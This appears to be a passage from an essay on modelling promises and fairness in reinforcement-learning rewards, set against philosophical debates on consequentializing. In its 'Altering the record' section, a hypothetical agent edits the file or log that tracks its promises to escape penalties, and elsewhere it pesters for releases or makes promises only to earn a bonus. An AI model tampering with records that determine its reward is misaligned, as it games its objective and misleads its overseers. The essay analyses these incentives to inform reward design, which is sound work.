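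A finite memory is provably enough exactly when the function has finitely many possible values and a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to each value. An unlimited count of doughnuts or favours doesn't meet these conditions.

In their main test, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for five customers, who are not always at the counter. In a second test, a bank divides loans between two groups while making a profit of at least 10%. Their algorithm, FairQCM, reuses each experience for other memory states, as CRM does with reward machines. It produced the fairest results in both tests, beating an agent with the same memory that didn't reuse experience, so its advantage came from learning more from the same record.

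Longer runs make complete records a problem. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, had an agent share two items per step among ten people, two of whom always benefited more than the rest. An agent that remembered everyone's total benefit did well in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than an agent with no memory. They had more success with a memory that fades:

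new memory = g × old memory + latest benefit

The number g is between 0 and 1. If the largest possible benefit is 1 and g is 0.9, the memory never exceeds 10, however long the run. A past benefit then loses half its weight in about seven steps. With g = 0.99, the agent stayed fair even over the longest runs.

Kumar and Yeoh also defend letting the record fade on moral grounds, since people tend to forgive old wrongs. In their example, Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. With a complete record, Bob would get almost everything until he caught up, which seems unfair to Alice, who took nothing from him.

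A fading record suits promises and favours much less well. With g = 0.9 per day, a promise made on Monday would lose 41% of its weight by Saturday, the day it falls due. The violinist's promise does weaken over the years, but only because the neighbour is going deaf. Tim's reason for gratitude grows stronger for more than twenty years, and by then the same formula would have reduced the flute's weight to almost nothing.

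## What does a reward-maximiser do with a promise in its state?

Suppose the record of promises is accurate and doesn't fade. A reward-maximising agent will keep a promise if it expects more reward from keeping it than from breaking it, but it will decide whether to make the promise, and what to do about the record afterwards, on the same basis.

In the two-day example, helping on day 2 earns 1, while resting earns 3 after silence and −2 after a promise. With γ = 0.9, promising on day 1 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the agent will then help, and silence is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, because it will then rest. The agent therefore promises only if promising itself brings it more than 1.8, perhaps because the friend offers something in return.

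### Avoiding promises and collecting them

Some of this reluctance is sensible. If the agent's car has a one-in-ten chance of not starting, which would force it to break the promise, promising is worth only 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2) = 0.63, and has to bring more than 2.07. People also hesitate to promise what they may be unable to do. But the agent is nearly as reluctant to make promises it is certain to keep. It would rather say "I'll probably come", if the friend will rely on that and the labelling function doesn't count it as a promise.

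A designer who wants the agent to promise more readily might add the same amount to both day-2 rewards after a promise:

| Amount added | Help after promising | Rest after promising | Value of promising | Value of silence | Choice on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.9 | 2.7 | silence |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | either |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 2.7 | promise |

The agent makes the same choice on day 2 in every row, because the added amount raises the rewards for helping and resting equally. But with 5 added, the agent promises in order to get the extra reward, even if the friend would have been just as happy to hire movers. So a judgement about which promises to keep doesn't determine the reward function. It requires helping to have a higher reward than resting after a promise, but leaves the level of both rewards open.

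The designer could cancel the effect by subtracting 4.5 (0.9 × 5) from the agent's reward when it promises. The two changes together would be a case of the reward shaping described earlier, which never changes the best policy. Adding 5 on day 2 without the subtraction is not a case of that shaping, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

The same problem arises in moral theory, as Smith (1997), in *A Paradox of Promising*, points out. Dean Baker has money for one temporary teacher. The Classics department would hire Baker's cousin after a fair search, but other departments need a teacher much more. Smith gives funding Classics a moral value of 2 and funding another department a value of 8, and subtracts 10 for breaking a promise. Whether keeping a promise should add anything turns out to matter a great deal:

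| What Baker does | Keeping a promise adds 10 | Keeping a promise adds 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises the money to Classics and funds Classics | 12 | 2 |
| Promises the money to Classics and funds another department | −2 | −2 |
| Makes no promise and funds Classics | 2 | 2 |
| Makes no promise and funds another department | 8 | 8 |

In the first column, Baker has a duty to promise the money to Classics and then hand it over. Smith thinks this is plainly wrong, and concludes that breaking a promise has negative value but keeping one has no value of its own. On this view, Baker should make no promise and fund the department that needs the teacher. The original two-day rewards already fit this view, since helping earns 1 with or without a promise.

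Promises can still be worth making for their effects. In another of Smith's cases, a dean promises three posts to Chemistry to attract an excellent head of department. Promising and delivering the posts is worth 16, compared with 11 for the best course without a promise. Smith's solution leaves a loophole, however. If Baker wrongly makes the promise to Classics, keeping it is worth 2 and breaking it is worth −2, so Baker ought to keep it and the cousin still gets the job.

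To support the asymmetry, Smith compares Pete, who pledges $25 to his old university and pays, with Tom, who pays $25 without a pledge. If nobody relied on the pledge, Pete doesn't seem to have acted any better than Tom. Lin, in *Promising to Do Wrong*, replies that a similar test would also remove the penalty for breaking a promise. Sandra promises her secretary that she will go shopping on Saturday, innocently confuses the days, and goes on Sunday, which hardly affects the secretary. She doesn't seem to have acted any worse than if she had never promised. The reply isn't decisive, because Sandra's confusion may excuse her, and the penalty could still apply to deliberate breaches. Lin distinguishes a reason's power to justify an act from its power to require one, and proposes that promising increases the power to require. An ordinary reward combines both powers in a single number.

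A bonus for keeping promises can also lead an agent to make many harmless promises. An agent that was going to shop on Saturday anyway could promise to do so, collect the bonus, and repeat this with all its other plans. Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises*, argues that utilitarians have a similar problem even without a bonus. If promises are valuable because they reassure people, there will often be a duty to make them. A woman whose town badly needs her as mayor would have a duty to promise to run as well as to run, and two people who would both feel more secure if they were married would have a duty to marry. Cholbi adds that a theory that also counts promise-keeping as a good in itself might require even more promises.

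In *Consequentialism and Promises*, Liberman (2020) thinks Cholbi exaggerates the problem, because Ned may not want Matilda to marry him out of duty. But Liberman accepts that some odd duties to promise would remain. These duties would remain for an artificial agent too. Even if the agent gets no reward for keeping promises, a reward for other people's peace of mind could make it promise far more often than anyone expects.

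### Altering the record

Once the agent has promised, the penalty gives it a reason to alter the record. Suppose the agent keeps the bit in a file and, on the morning of day 2, can change it from "promised" to "not promised", which reduces its reward by c. Helping earns 1, while clearing the bit and resting earns 3 − c, so the agent clears the bit whenever c is less than 2.

An agent that expects to clear the bit will also promise more freely. If clearing it reduces reward by 0.5, promising is worth 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so the agent will promise in return for any reward above 0.45, instead of requiring more than 1.8. It will then rest on day 2, and its record will contain no broken promises.

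With 5 added to the rewards after a promise, the agent has the opposite incentive. If it stayed silent on day 1, it can set the bit to "promised" and help, which earns 6 − c. This is more than the 3 it would get from resting if c is less than 3. With 2 added, the agent does equally well with either value of the bit, so it won't give up any reward to change it. But choosing the right amount to add requires knowing exactly what the agent would earn without a promise. If resting after silence earns 4 instead of 3, the agent will again clear the bit if c is less than 1.

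The equivalence theorem doesn't cover an agent that can change the record without changing anything else. Thiébaux and colleagues require the augmented MDP to have the same actions as the original process, and an action that changes only the record has no counterpart in the original process.

Adding "edit the file" to the original process doesn't make it equivalent to the augmented one, because the agent's totals for day 2 differ. In the original process, the history is now "promise, edit, rest", and a reward that depends on the history still includes the penalty for resting after a promise, so the total is −2 − c. In the augmented process, the state is "at home, not promised", so the penalty doesn't apply and the total is 3 − c.

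If the state were the whole history, it would still include both the promise and the edit. A bit that followed the temporal-logic formula for an outstanding promise would also still mark the promise as outstanding, because editing a file is neither helping nor being released. But this assumes the history is what actually happened. If it is a log that the agent can rewrite, the agent can edit it just as it edited the file. The designer has to keep whatever determines the reward out of the agent's reach, or reliably detect edits and penalise them by at least 2.

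Persuading the friend to release the agent is different, because a release is an event in the original process. If the agent loses less than 2 in reward by pestering the friend, it will pester, and the theorem still holds. The problem is that the reward function or the labels treat a grudging release like one given freely.

People can change their own duties in many other ways. Smith mentions someone who lends a car to a neighbour to avoid having to lend it to a brother. *The morality of creating and eliminating duties* (2019) applies Smith's asymmetry to duties in general, so that fulfilling a duty has zero value and violating it has negative value. If that is right, having a duty never makes an agent's options better in themselves, so an agent that cares only about this value loses nothing by escaping a duty, unless the escape violates another one.

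### Breaking one promise to keep two

Suppose that each broken promise carries a penalty of 5, and that keeping a promise today would force the agent to break two others tomorrow. Tomorrow's two penalties are discounted to a total of 10γ, so the agent breaks today's promise whenever γ is greater than 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the two later penalties count as 9 if the promises are due tomorrow, 10 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 5.3 if they are due in six days, and about 4.8 if they are due in seven. The agent would therefore break today's promise to keep two due in six days but not two due in seven, although it is hard to see why the extra day should matter morally.

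Moral theories disagree about trades of this kind. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore contrasts theories that have side constraints with theories that weigh aims against each other. A side constraint, as Robert Nozick understood it, forbids a kind of act whatever the agent hopes to achieve by it, even if the aim is to commit fewer such acts in future. Any exceptions must be part of the description of the forbidden act. In a theory that weighs aims, keeping a promise is one aim among others, and a large enough gain can outweigh it.

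The philosopher W. D. Ross weighed duties in this way. In an example Liberman discusses, keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would do 1,001 for another. Ross thought common sense favours keeping the promise, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. A penalty of 5 has the same effect but sets an exact threshold, so the agent breaks its promise if it can gain more than 5 by doing so.

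A side constraint is more like the filter described earlier, which removes forbidden actions from the agent's options. If the filter removes every action that breaks a promise, the agent can be left with no options. In an example Portmore takes from earlier work, Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week, and realises that he can help either Mark alone or both Bill and Frank. The reward function gives a higher reward for helping Bill and Frank, which is also what Portmore thinks Joe should do.

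Portmore counts this case against side constraints. A defender could reply that a constraint applies only if the agent has some option that breaks no promises. That would handle Joe's case but leave the trade between today and tomorrow unsettled, because the result depends on what counts as an option. If the options are today's acts, one of them breaks no promise and the agent must choose it, but if they are plans for both days, every plan breaks at least one promise and the constraint doesn't apply.

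The reason the agent would break tomorrow's promises also matters. Suppose it could keep all three, but if it keeps today's, it will give in to temptation tomorrow and break the other two. Portmore thinks it should keep today's promise, because doing so is part of the best available plan, keeping all three. Q-learning should eventually favour the same action, because it estimates each action's value assuming that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

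### Abe, Bert and Carl

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes Abe, who could break his own promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Intuitively, this would be wrong if everything else is equal. Treating a broken promise as bad in itself doesn't account for this, because two broken promises are then worse than one. If Abe's reward function subtracts 5 for every broken promise, whoever made it, he loses 5 by breaking his promise and 10 by keeping it.

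The usual reply is that the value of an outcome can depend on who evaluates it. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise and the other two break theirs. A bystander has no reason to share this preference.

A designer can easily make this change in a reward function by having the labelling function register "Abe breaks a promise" instead of "someone breaks a promise". Abe then loses no reward by keeping his word, even if Bert and Carl break theirs, because they have their own reward functions. If the designer trained all three robots to maximise one shared total, it would no longer matter who broke a promise, and each robot would break one promise to prevent the others from breaking two.

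Portmore allows Abe to give other people's promises some weight. He thinks it would be permissible to break a promise to help a friend move if doing so prevented a thousand other people from breaking comparable promises. Suppose that Abe loses 5 for breaking his own promise and w for each promise that someone else breaks. He keeps his promise in the original case if 2w is less than 5, and breaks it in the thousand-person case if 1,000w is more than 5. Any w between 0.005 and 2.5 gives both verdicts, so again the verdicts don't determine most of the reward function.

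Agent-relative value is controversial as a moral theory. Liberman notes that many philosophers think a theory that judges acts by their outcomes must be neutral between people. Brad Hooker complains that a theory with enough special values to match common sense explains very little. These objections don't prevent a designer from writing the reward function.

### Does it matter when the agent breaks a promise?

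Agent-relative value doesn't stop an agent from committing one breach now to prevent two of its own later. That may be right for promises, as Joe's case suggests, but it seems wrong for more serious acts. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) discusses cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone on a footbridge pushes a large man into its path. If a villain started the trolley, pushing the man reduces the number of murders from five to one, but an agent that minimises only its own murders won't push him.

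But suppose the person on the footbridge is the villain who endangered the five. Pushing the man now would reduce the villain's own murders from five to one, and it still seems wrong. Muñoz notes that a ranking of outcomes can match this judgement if the badness of killing is relative to the time as well as to the agent. Killing someone now is then worse, from the agent's present point of view, than the deaths the agent's earlier act will cause.

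Lowering the discount factor has a similar effect on promises, but it also makes the agent careless. With γ = 0.4, the agent won't break one promise today to keep two tomorrow, because those two count as only 4. But it will do something today that makes it break a promise tomorrow if the reward today is above 2.

Giving extra weight to present breaches creates a different problem, because the agent's preferences then change from one day to the next, as they did in Pitis's example of the agent that kept putting off work. Suppose that a breach counts as 15 on the day it happens and as 5 while it is still in the future, with no other discounting. On Monday, the agent compares one breach on Tuesday, which counts as 5, with two on Wednesday, which count as 10, so it plans to break Tuesday's promise. On Tuesday they count as 15 and 10, so it keeps that promise and has to break the other two. No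 discounted reward can rank the two plans differently on Monday and Tuesday, even if it depends on the whole history, because a day's delay multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

Portmore avoids time-relative value by asking which act was wrong. In a case from Frances Kamm, someone has planted a bomb that will kill five people, and can now save them only by shooting another person and putting the body over the bomb. For Portmore, the most important aim here is to avoid treating people as mere means, which roughly means using them without their consent in a way they could reasonably refuse. The bomber has already treated the five this way and can't undo it, so shooting a sixth person would only add another such act.

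Whether a reward function gives an agent a reason to undo an earlier wrong depends on when the penalty arrives. Suppose a bomber has planted a bomb that will kill five people, the penalty is 5 per victim, and shooting one person would prevent the explosion. If the bomber lost the 25 on planting the bomb, he gains nothing by shooting anyone. If he will lose it when the bomb explodes, he can reduce his loss to 5 by shooting one person. Likewise, suppose an agent has promised to help with two moves on Saturday and sells the van it needs for them. A penalty at the time of the sale gives it no reason to get the van back, but a penalty on Saturday does, even if getting it back means breaking another promise.

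Portmore also considers a solution that makes value relative to neither the agent nor the time. Everyone would aim to prevent people from breaking promises in order to prevent other broken promises. A reward function could subtract 15 for a breach of this kind and 5 for an ordinary one, whoever commits it. Abe would then keep his promise, because breaking it would subtract 15 and keeping it would subtract 10. An agent that could break one promise today to keep two tomorrow would also keep today's, and its plans on Monday and Tuesday would be consistent.

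Portmore rejects this solution because it would forbid Joe to break his promise to Mark for the sake of Bill and Frank. It would also be hard to implement, because the labelling function would have to detect why an agent broke a promise. With these numbers and γ = 0.9, the agent would still break one promise today to keep four tomorrow, because the four count as 18 after discounting.

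## Does the enlarged state explain why a promise binds?

Moral philosophers have their own version of state augmentation, called consequentializing, which replaces a moral theory with a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes a recipe from the philosopher James Dreier, which is to build into the consequences whatever features of an act matter under the theory. If a theory forbids breaking promises, its consequentialist counterpart treats a broken promise as a bad consequence. The recipe doesn't specify how bad that consequence is, but if the ban is absolute, a broken promise has to outweigh everything else.

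The recipe needs a broad notion of an outcome. An act's narrow outcome consists of its later effects, and two ways of spending Saturday can have equally good effects even though one breaks a promise. Its broad outcome is everything that would be the case if the agent did the act, including the act itself and, on some versions, the past. Moving from narrow to broad outcomes is like moving from the state "at home" to "at home, promised", because both changes let the score depend on something it previously ignored.

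Brown calls two theories deontically equivalent if they classify the same acts as right and the same acts as wrong. This relation is weaker than the equivalence between an NMRDP and its augmented MDP, which preserves the value of every policy. The equivalence theorem also assumes a reward on histories, whereas a moral theory may provide only verdicts, which a designer then has to turn into numbers.

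### A reward for doing what is permitted

A general method exists if the theory permits at least one available action after every history. Let P(h) be the set of actions that the theory permits after history h, and define

R(h, a) = 0 if a is in P(h), and −1 otherwise

For any policy π, let Fₖ be the probability that the agent does something forbidden at step k. The value of the policy is then

V(π) = −(F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + …)

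No policy has a value above 0, and some reach 0 because the agent always has a permitted action available. Since every power of γ is positive, the total is 0 only if every Fₖ is 0. So a policy is optimal exactly when the agent takes only permitted actions on the histories it can reach under that policy. This reward is Markovian only if the record tracks whatever determines P(h).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the same idea the "Footian Procedure", which ranks the outcome of every permitted act above that of every forbidden alternative.

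Suppose that in the two-day example the theory requires the agent to help after a promise and otherwise leaves it free. Resting after a promise then earns −1 and everything else earns 0. The agent no longer has an incentive to avoid promising, as it did when resting after silence earned 3, or to promise just for the reward, as it did when the designer added 5 to the rewards after a promise. But it also has no incentive to go beyond its duty, because helping after silence earns no more than resting.

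An agent that always stays silent is optimal even if it would rest after promising, because it never makes a promise. The designer can rule out such a policy by requiring optimality from every history onwards, including histories the agent would never reach.

This reward contains the same information as the verdicts. The designer has to know P(h) to fill in the table of rewards, and anyone with the table can recover P(h) by listing the actions that earn 0. Resting instead of helping earns −1 only because the theory forbids it, so the −1 can't explain why the theory forbids it.

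The size of the penalties is also arbitrary. The designer could subtract 7 for a broken promise, or 1 for a broken promise and 100 for a white lie, and the optimal policies would stay the same. The numbers therefore don't measure how wrong these acts are.

As Sachs (2008) points out in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, a list of commandments can reproduce a set of verdicts just as a reward can, with one "do" or "don't" for each verdict. The filter that removes forbidden actions from an agent's options works like such a list. An agent with the filter and an optimal agent with the permitted-act reward will both do only permitted acts, so the existence of the reward is no evidence that promises bind because of their outcomes. Sachs distinguishes a moral principle, which gives conditions under which an act is wrong, from a claim about what makes it wrong, and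 the permitted-act reward supplies at most the principle.

### When every option is wrong

The construction fails in a moral dilemma, where the theory permits nothing, because the optimal act is then a forbidden one. Suppose an agent has promised to help both Ana and Ben on Saturday morning but can help only one, and its theory forbids breaking any promise for any reason. Every option earns −1, so the table still marks each one as wrong. But since no option earns more, helping Ana and helping Ben are both optimal, although the theory forbids both.

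The problem also affects earlier choices. Suppose the agent has also made the same clashing promises for Sunday and has promised to have lunch with Dan on Friday. If it skips the lunch, it can do both of Ben's jobs early and avoid both clashes, for a total of −1. If it goes to the lunch, it faces a dilemma on each of the next two days, for a total of −0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71 with γ = 0.9. The agent therefore skips the lunch, even though going was permitted. Without dilemmas, breaking a promise could never give a higher total, because an agent that acted permissibly today could also do so on every later day.

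The designer could instead award 0 for every option in a dilemma. The agent would then go to lunch with Dan, but it would have no reason to avoid making clashing promises, unless the theory forbids making them too.

Dreier considers theories that allow dilemmas implausible. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests ranking the outcomes in a circle, so that A is above B, B is above C, and C is above A. Every option then has a better alternative, which makes each one wrong. Ordinary rewards can't produce this ranking, because they are numbers and one of them must be the largest.

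### What a single ranking can reproduce

Dilemmas are one of three obstacles to consequentializing in Brown's analysis. Brown treats outcomes as possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be. A choice consists of an agent and a finite set of worlds, any of which the agent could bring about. Brown asks when a single ranking of worlds can put exactly the right options at the top in every choice, and proves that this is possible if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

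- Agent neutrality: if two agents face the same set of worlds, the same options are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in some choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

The proof builds the ranking from choices between two worlds. World x counts as at least as good as world y if x is right when they are the only options. Since there are no dilemmas, any two worlds can be compared.

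The ranking also has to be transitive. Suppose that x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but x is not at least as good as z. Then x is wrong when the only alternative is z, so z must be right there. By dominance, x is wrong whenever z is available, including in a choice among all three. If y were right in that choice, dominance would make x wrong against y alone, but x is right there, so y is wrong. If z were right, dominance would make y wrong against z alone, but y is right there, so z is wrong too. All three options are therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that there are no dilemmas.

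Brown gives examples of theories that violate each condition:

| Condition | Theory that violates it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | Never violate a right yourself, even to prevent others from violating more | In one world only Abe violates a right, and in another only Bert does. Each must choose the world in which the other does. |
| No moral dilemmas | Never violate a right, where rights can conflict | Every option violates somebody's right |
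| Dominance | Choose any world with at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative | A total of 80 is wrong if the alternatives are 100 and 120, but right if they are 100 and 60 |

The permitted-act reward needs only the condition about dilemmas. Different agents can have different reward functions, so the theory doesn't have to be agent-neutral. It doesn't have to satisfy dominance either, because the reward for an action is specific to a history and a set of alternatives.

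This freedom makes the result less interesting. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) discusses Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest whom politeness forbids to take the largest piece of cake. If there is a large, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium one. If the large piece is gone, the medium piece is the largest, so the guest must leave it. No ranking of the three pieces gives both verdicts, because the medium piece would have to be as good as the small one in the first case and worse in the second.

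A ranking becomes possible if "medium piece when there is a large one" and "medium piece when there isn't" count as different options. If the description of each option includes the whole context, no option appears in two choices, and a ranking can match the verdicts trivially. Dietrich and List call such a ranking completely uninformative, since it only lists the verdicts. Using the whole history as the state has the same effect. A small record is more informative. If one bit is enough to determine what the agent may do, then a huge number of histories are morally alike except in that one respect, which someone could dispute.

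Brown also considers whether a counterpart theory is the original theory in another form or only a replica of it. A painter hired to paint a red house blue hasn't done so by building a blue replica next door. On the consequentializer's behalf, Brown defines "the good" as whatever ought to be maximised. The original theory then has a good if exactly one ranking fits its verdicts. By this standard, the permitted-act reward doesn't identify a good, because many sets of penalties fit equally well. A designer can use any of them, but the choice won't show how bad it is to break a promise.

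### Are the verdicts all that matters?

Dreier holds that all that matters in a moral view is which acts it counts as right and wrong. If two theories agree about every act, they differ only in notation, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit do. Suppose one person thinks that equality makes an outcome good, and another thinks that equality isn't good but helps to make right the acts that produce it. Dreier thinks they would soon realise that they don't disagree. If Dreier is right, the explanatory objection to the enlarged state fails, because "resting after a promise earns −1" and "the promise binds" would be two ways of writing the same thing.

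In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder replies with a simple theory from Robert Nozick, which requires people to maximise the happiness of all living beings but never to sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in amounts, and one creature's gain can outweigh another's loss, whereas the ban only sorts acts into allowed and forbidden. Schroeder argues that someone who holds this theory has good grounds to call happiness a good and to refuse to call obedience to the ban another. This kind of difference doesn't show in a reward function. In the original two-day example, the agent can't tell that the −2 for resting after a promise combines a reward with a penalty.

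Schroeder also distinguishes three arguments for consequentializing, which people often run together:

- The intuitive argument, which Portmore defends, is that consequentialism contains an attractive idea, roughly that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. Consequentializing keeps this idea while avoiding unacceptable verdicts.
- The assimilation argument, which Dreier defends, is that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same theory.
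- The pragmatic argument is that the consequentialist form is useful, whether or not it is true.

The intuitive and assimilation arguments conflict, because the first treats consequentialism as more attractive than its rivals and the second treats those rivals as forms of consequentialism. The case for state augmentation in reinforcement learning is pragmatic. Researchers enlarge the state so that they can use methods designed for MDPs, much as the philosopher Seth Lazar restates duties as rankings so that he can use decision theory when the facts are uncertain. They don't need a view about why promises bind to do this. Three other philosophers who consequentialize for practical reasons, Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, admit that their models misrepresent or obscure the justifications that people would give for their acts.

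Schroeder warns that even a purely practical model can influence the conclusions people draw from it. In health economics, for example, the simplest cost-effectiveness analysis adds up health benefits without considering who receives them. Economists can include a concern for fair distribution, but they rarely do. When Christopher Murray discussed how to construct a widely used measure of disease burden, he proposed adjusting it for ethical values only where there was a consensus. He found a good deal of evidence that most people care about distribution, but the evidence conflicted on the details, so he left distribution out. The simplest version of the model became the default, and people who wanted to change it had to justify the change.

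Schroeder's other example is Paul McNamara's logic of moral concepts, which ranks all possible worlds in a single order. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people would say this is wrong even though it has a better result than the permissible alternatives. In a single ranking, the only place for the act is just below the permissible ones, next to minor failings such as giving slightly too little to charity. The permitted-act reward has a similar fault, because breaking a promise in order to vaccinate a village and breaking it in order to take a nap both earn −1 if the theory forbids both. A designer could keep the difference by recording the good an act does and the duties it violates as two numbers, but a standard MDP agent needs a single number.

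### The past is the same whatever the agent does

Muñoz argues that consequentializing undermines the reason people had for being consequentialists. Muñoz takes that reason to be Action as Production, the view that to act is simply to aim at producing some outcome. If that view is right, only outcomes can count for or against an act. Muñoz calls reasons based on outcomes telic reasons. Responsive reasons, by contrast, come from the situation the agent faces, such as "I made a promise" or "they have a right".

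A comparison with belief shows why it matters whether action is only a way of producing results. If a despot offers somebody a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the money may be a reason to arrange to be hypnotised, but it doesn't support the belief. Belief is a response to the truth, not a way of producing results. If keeping a promise is also partly a response to something, showing that breaking it would have the best results doesn't settle whether breaking it is permissible.

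A consequentializer might try to include the promise in the broad outcome, since some broad outcomes contain the past. Muñoz replies that the past is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't make one option's outcome worse than another's. If a past fact nevertheless makes a moral difference, it is acting as a responsive reason.

The augmented MDP makes this easy to check. In the state "at home, promised", the agent has promised whether it now helps or rests. Suppose the designer gives the promise a value of its own and adds it to the value of the act:

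R(record, act) = f(record) + g(act)

On day 2, f(record) is the same for helping and resting, so it can't affect which is better. If g is higher for helping, the agent should help whether or not it promised, and if g is higher for resting, it should rest either way. So no value placed on the promise, however large, can make the agent help if it promised and rest if it didn't.

The original rewards succeed because they don't have this form. After a promise, helping earns 1 − (−2) = 3 more than resting, but after silence it earns 3 − 1 = 2 less. The promise changes how the two acts compare, so it is a condition on the reward, not a result that the agent could promote on day 2. On day 1, however, the agent can still decide what the record will be, so it treats the record as a result and may avoid making promises or make too many.

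The consequentializer can reply that another fact does depend on what the agent does on day 2, namely whether anyone breaks a promise. Resting brings about a broken promise, and helping prevents one. This reply follows Dreier's recipe again and yields a telic reason. Muñoz answers that outcomes alone can't explain what makes an act a breach.

The argument was originally about killing. In it, a villain can make people vanish by willing it. In one case, five people are about to vanish, and the villain saves them by making a sixth vanish instead. In another, all six are about to vanish, and the villain, who can save either the five or the one, saves the five. The later effects are the same, but only in the first case does the villain kill someone. Promises allow a similar comparison. Two people rest on Saturday while movers do the work, nobody is disappointed, and everything afterwards goes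 the same way. If only one of them had promised to help, only that person broke a promise, and the earlier promise distinguishes their acts.

Muñoz's argument is compatible with ranking broad outcomes. A person choosing on Saturday can still compare "I break my promise" with "I keep it" and prefer the second. Muñoz argues that somebody who makes this comparison has already let the past matter, and so can't dismiss "I promised" as the wrong kind of thing to be a reason. The argument doesn't count against people who use the ranking only as a tool.

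### Portmore's replies

In an older objection, E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross held that if a broken promise is bad at all, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong, so its badness can't explain why it is wrong. The permitted-act reward is open to the same objection, since the designer derives the −1 from the verdict that the act is wrong.

Portmore thinks Carritt and Ross have the order backwards. Every intentional act has some aim, even if the aim is just to do the act, as when someone runs for the sake of running. Portmore finds it natural to conclude that reasons for acting derive from reasons for preferring some outcomes to others. On this view, Abe should keep his promise because he has most reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it.

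This may seem to leave out the person Abe made the promise to. Christopher Howard raises a similar worry about a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He objects that consequentializers have to explain your duty to refuse by your preference for keeping your own hands clean, when they should explain it by the value of the person you would kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply on behalf of consequentializers like Portmore. The victim's value can explain why you should prefer not to kill, and that preference can explain why killing is wrong, so the wrongness still derives ultimately from the victim.

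The same structure can be applied to Teichmann's flowers example. Emily's drive to the hospital gives the sender a reason to prefer that she gets flowers, which in turn gives the sender a reason to send them. The past fact is still the source of the reason, but a backward-looking reason now supports the ranking.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the preference adds anything to the explanation. It would if people could judge what they should prefer without first deciding what someone should do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sergio can save only one of two groups of people from drowning. A parent whose child is in the smaller group should presumably hope that Sergio saves that group, even if Sergio ought to save the larger one. So what a person should prefer can differ from what someone ought to do.

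The two are harder to separate when the act is one's own. Portmore does more than restate the verdict when he appeals to Abe's special responsibility for his own promises. But a defender of backward-looking reasons could also accept that Abe has this responsibility, and add that he has it in this case because he promised.

Ross and Portmore would disagree about an agent who had made a promise but had no reason to prefer that it be kept. Portmore's view would allow the agent to break it, while on Ross's view the promise itself would still be a reason not to. If everyone who makes a binding promise also has a reason to prefer keeping it, actual cases can't settle which of them is right.

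### The same verdicts for different reasons

Dietrich and List describe moral theories by their reasons as well as their verdicts. On their account, a theory specifies which properties of the options matter in each context, and how sets of those properties weigh against each other. Some properties belong to an option in any context. For example, a vegetarian meal is vegetarian whatever else is on the menu. Other properties also depend on the context, such as being the highest-calorie meal on the menu. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist if only properties of the first kind ever matter.

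Here are two theories that agree about every act in the two-day example, when the agent must help after a promise and is otherwise free:

| | What counts against an act | When it matters | Is the theory consequentialist on this definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise-breaking theory | Breaking a promise | Always | No, because resting breaks a promise only in some contexts |
| Resting theory | Resting | Only after a promise | Yes, because resting is resting in any context |

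Both theories lead to the same permitted-act reward, so nobody could tell from the rewards which one the designer had in mind. Most people would probably think the promise-breaking theory better explains what is wrong with staying at home.

How the designer divides the information between states and actions also matters. Dietrich and List allow the context to include past history, but they advise keeping that history out of the descriptions of the options, so that one can ask whether an act permissible in one context would also be permissible in another. State augmentation follows this advice by putting the promise in the state, so "rest" is the same action whether or not the agent promised. If the designer replaced it with two actions, "rest after promising" and "rest after silence", the rewards wouldn't change, but breaking a promise would be a property of the option in every context, and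 a theory that forbids it would count as consequentialist. An augmented MDP in its usual form is therefore closer to a theory on which the situation determines what counts for or against an act.

Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, argues that some theories differ from their consequentialized counterparts even in their verdicts. Derek Parfit imagined a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee only because it suits him. On a Kantian or Aristotelian theory, Hurley says, the gangster does the right kind of thing but doesn't act rightly, because that requires acting for the right reasons. Hurley compares this to the difference between true belief and knowledge. A ranking based only on what people do will miss the verdict that the gangster doesn't act rightly. If the consequentializer adds the agent's reasons to the outcome, the best outcome becomes "the agent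 does the right thing for the right reasons", and the ranking has incorporated the original theory.

Many philosophers would reply that the second verdict is about the gangster, not the act. But on either view, a robot that helps only to avoid losing a point gets the same reward as one that cares about its promise. Their motives may still lead them to act differently in other situations. The gangster might pocket excess change, or leave without paying if he noticed the security camera was broken. A reward function that covers those histories can penalise those acts, but it can't distinguish two agents that would act alike in every possible history.

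### Does the record presuppose a backward-looking reason?

The enlarged state arguably accommodates backward-looking reasons, because it includes the past fact and the agent's choice depends on that fact. But it may also presuppose such reasons, because the designer had to regard the promise as a reason before deciding to record it and attach a penalty for breaking it.

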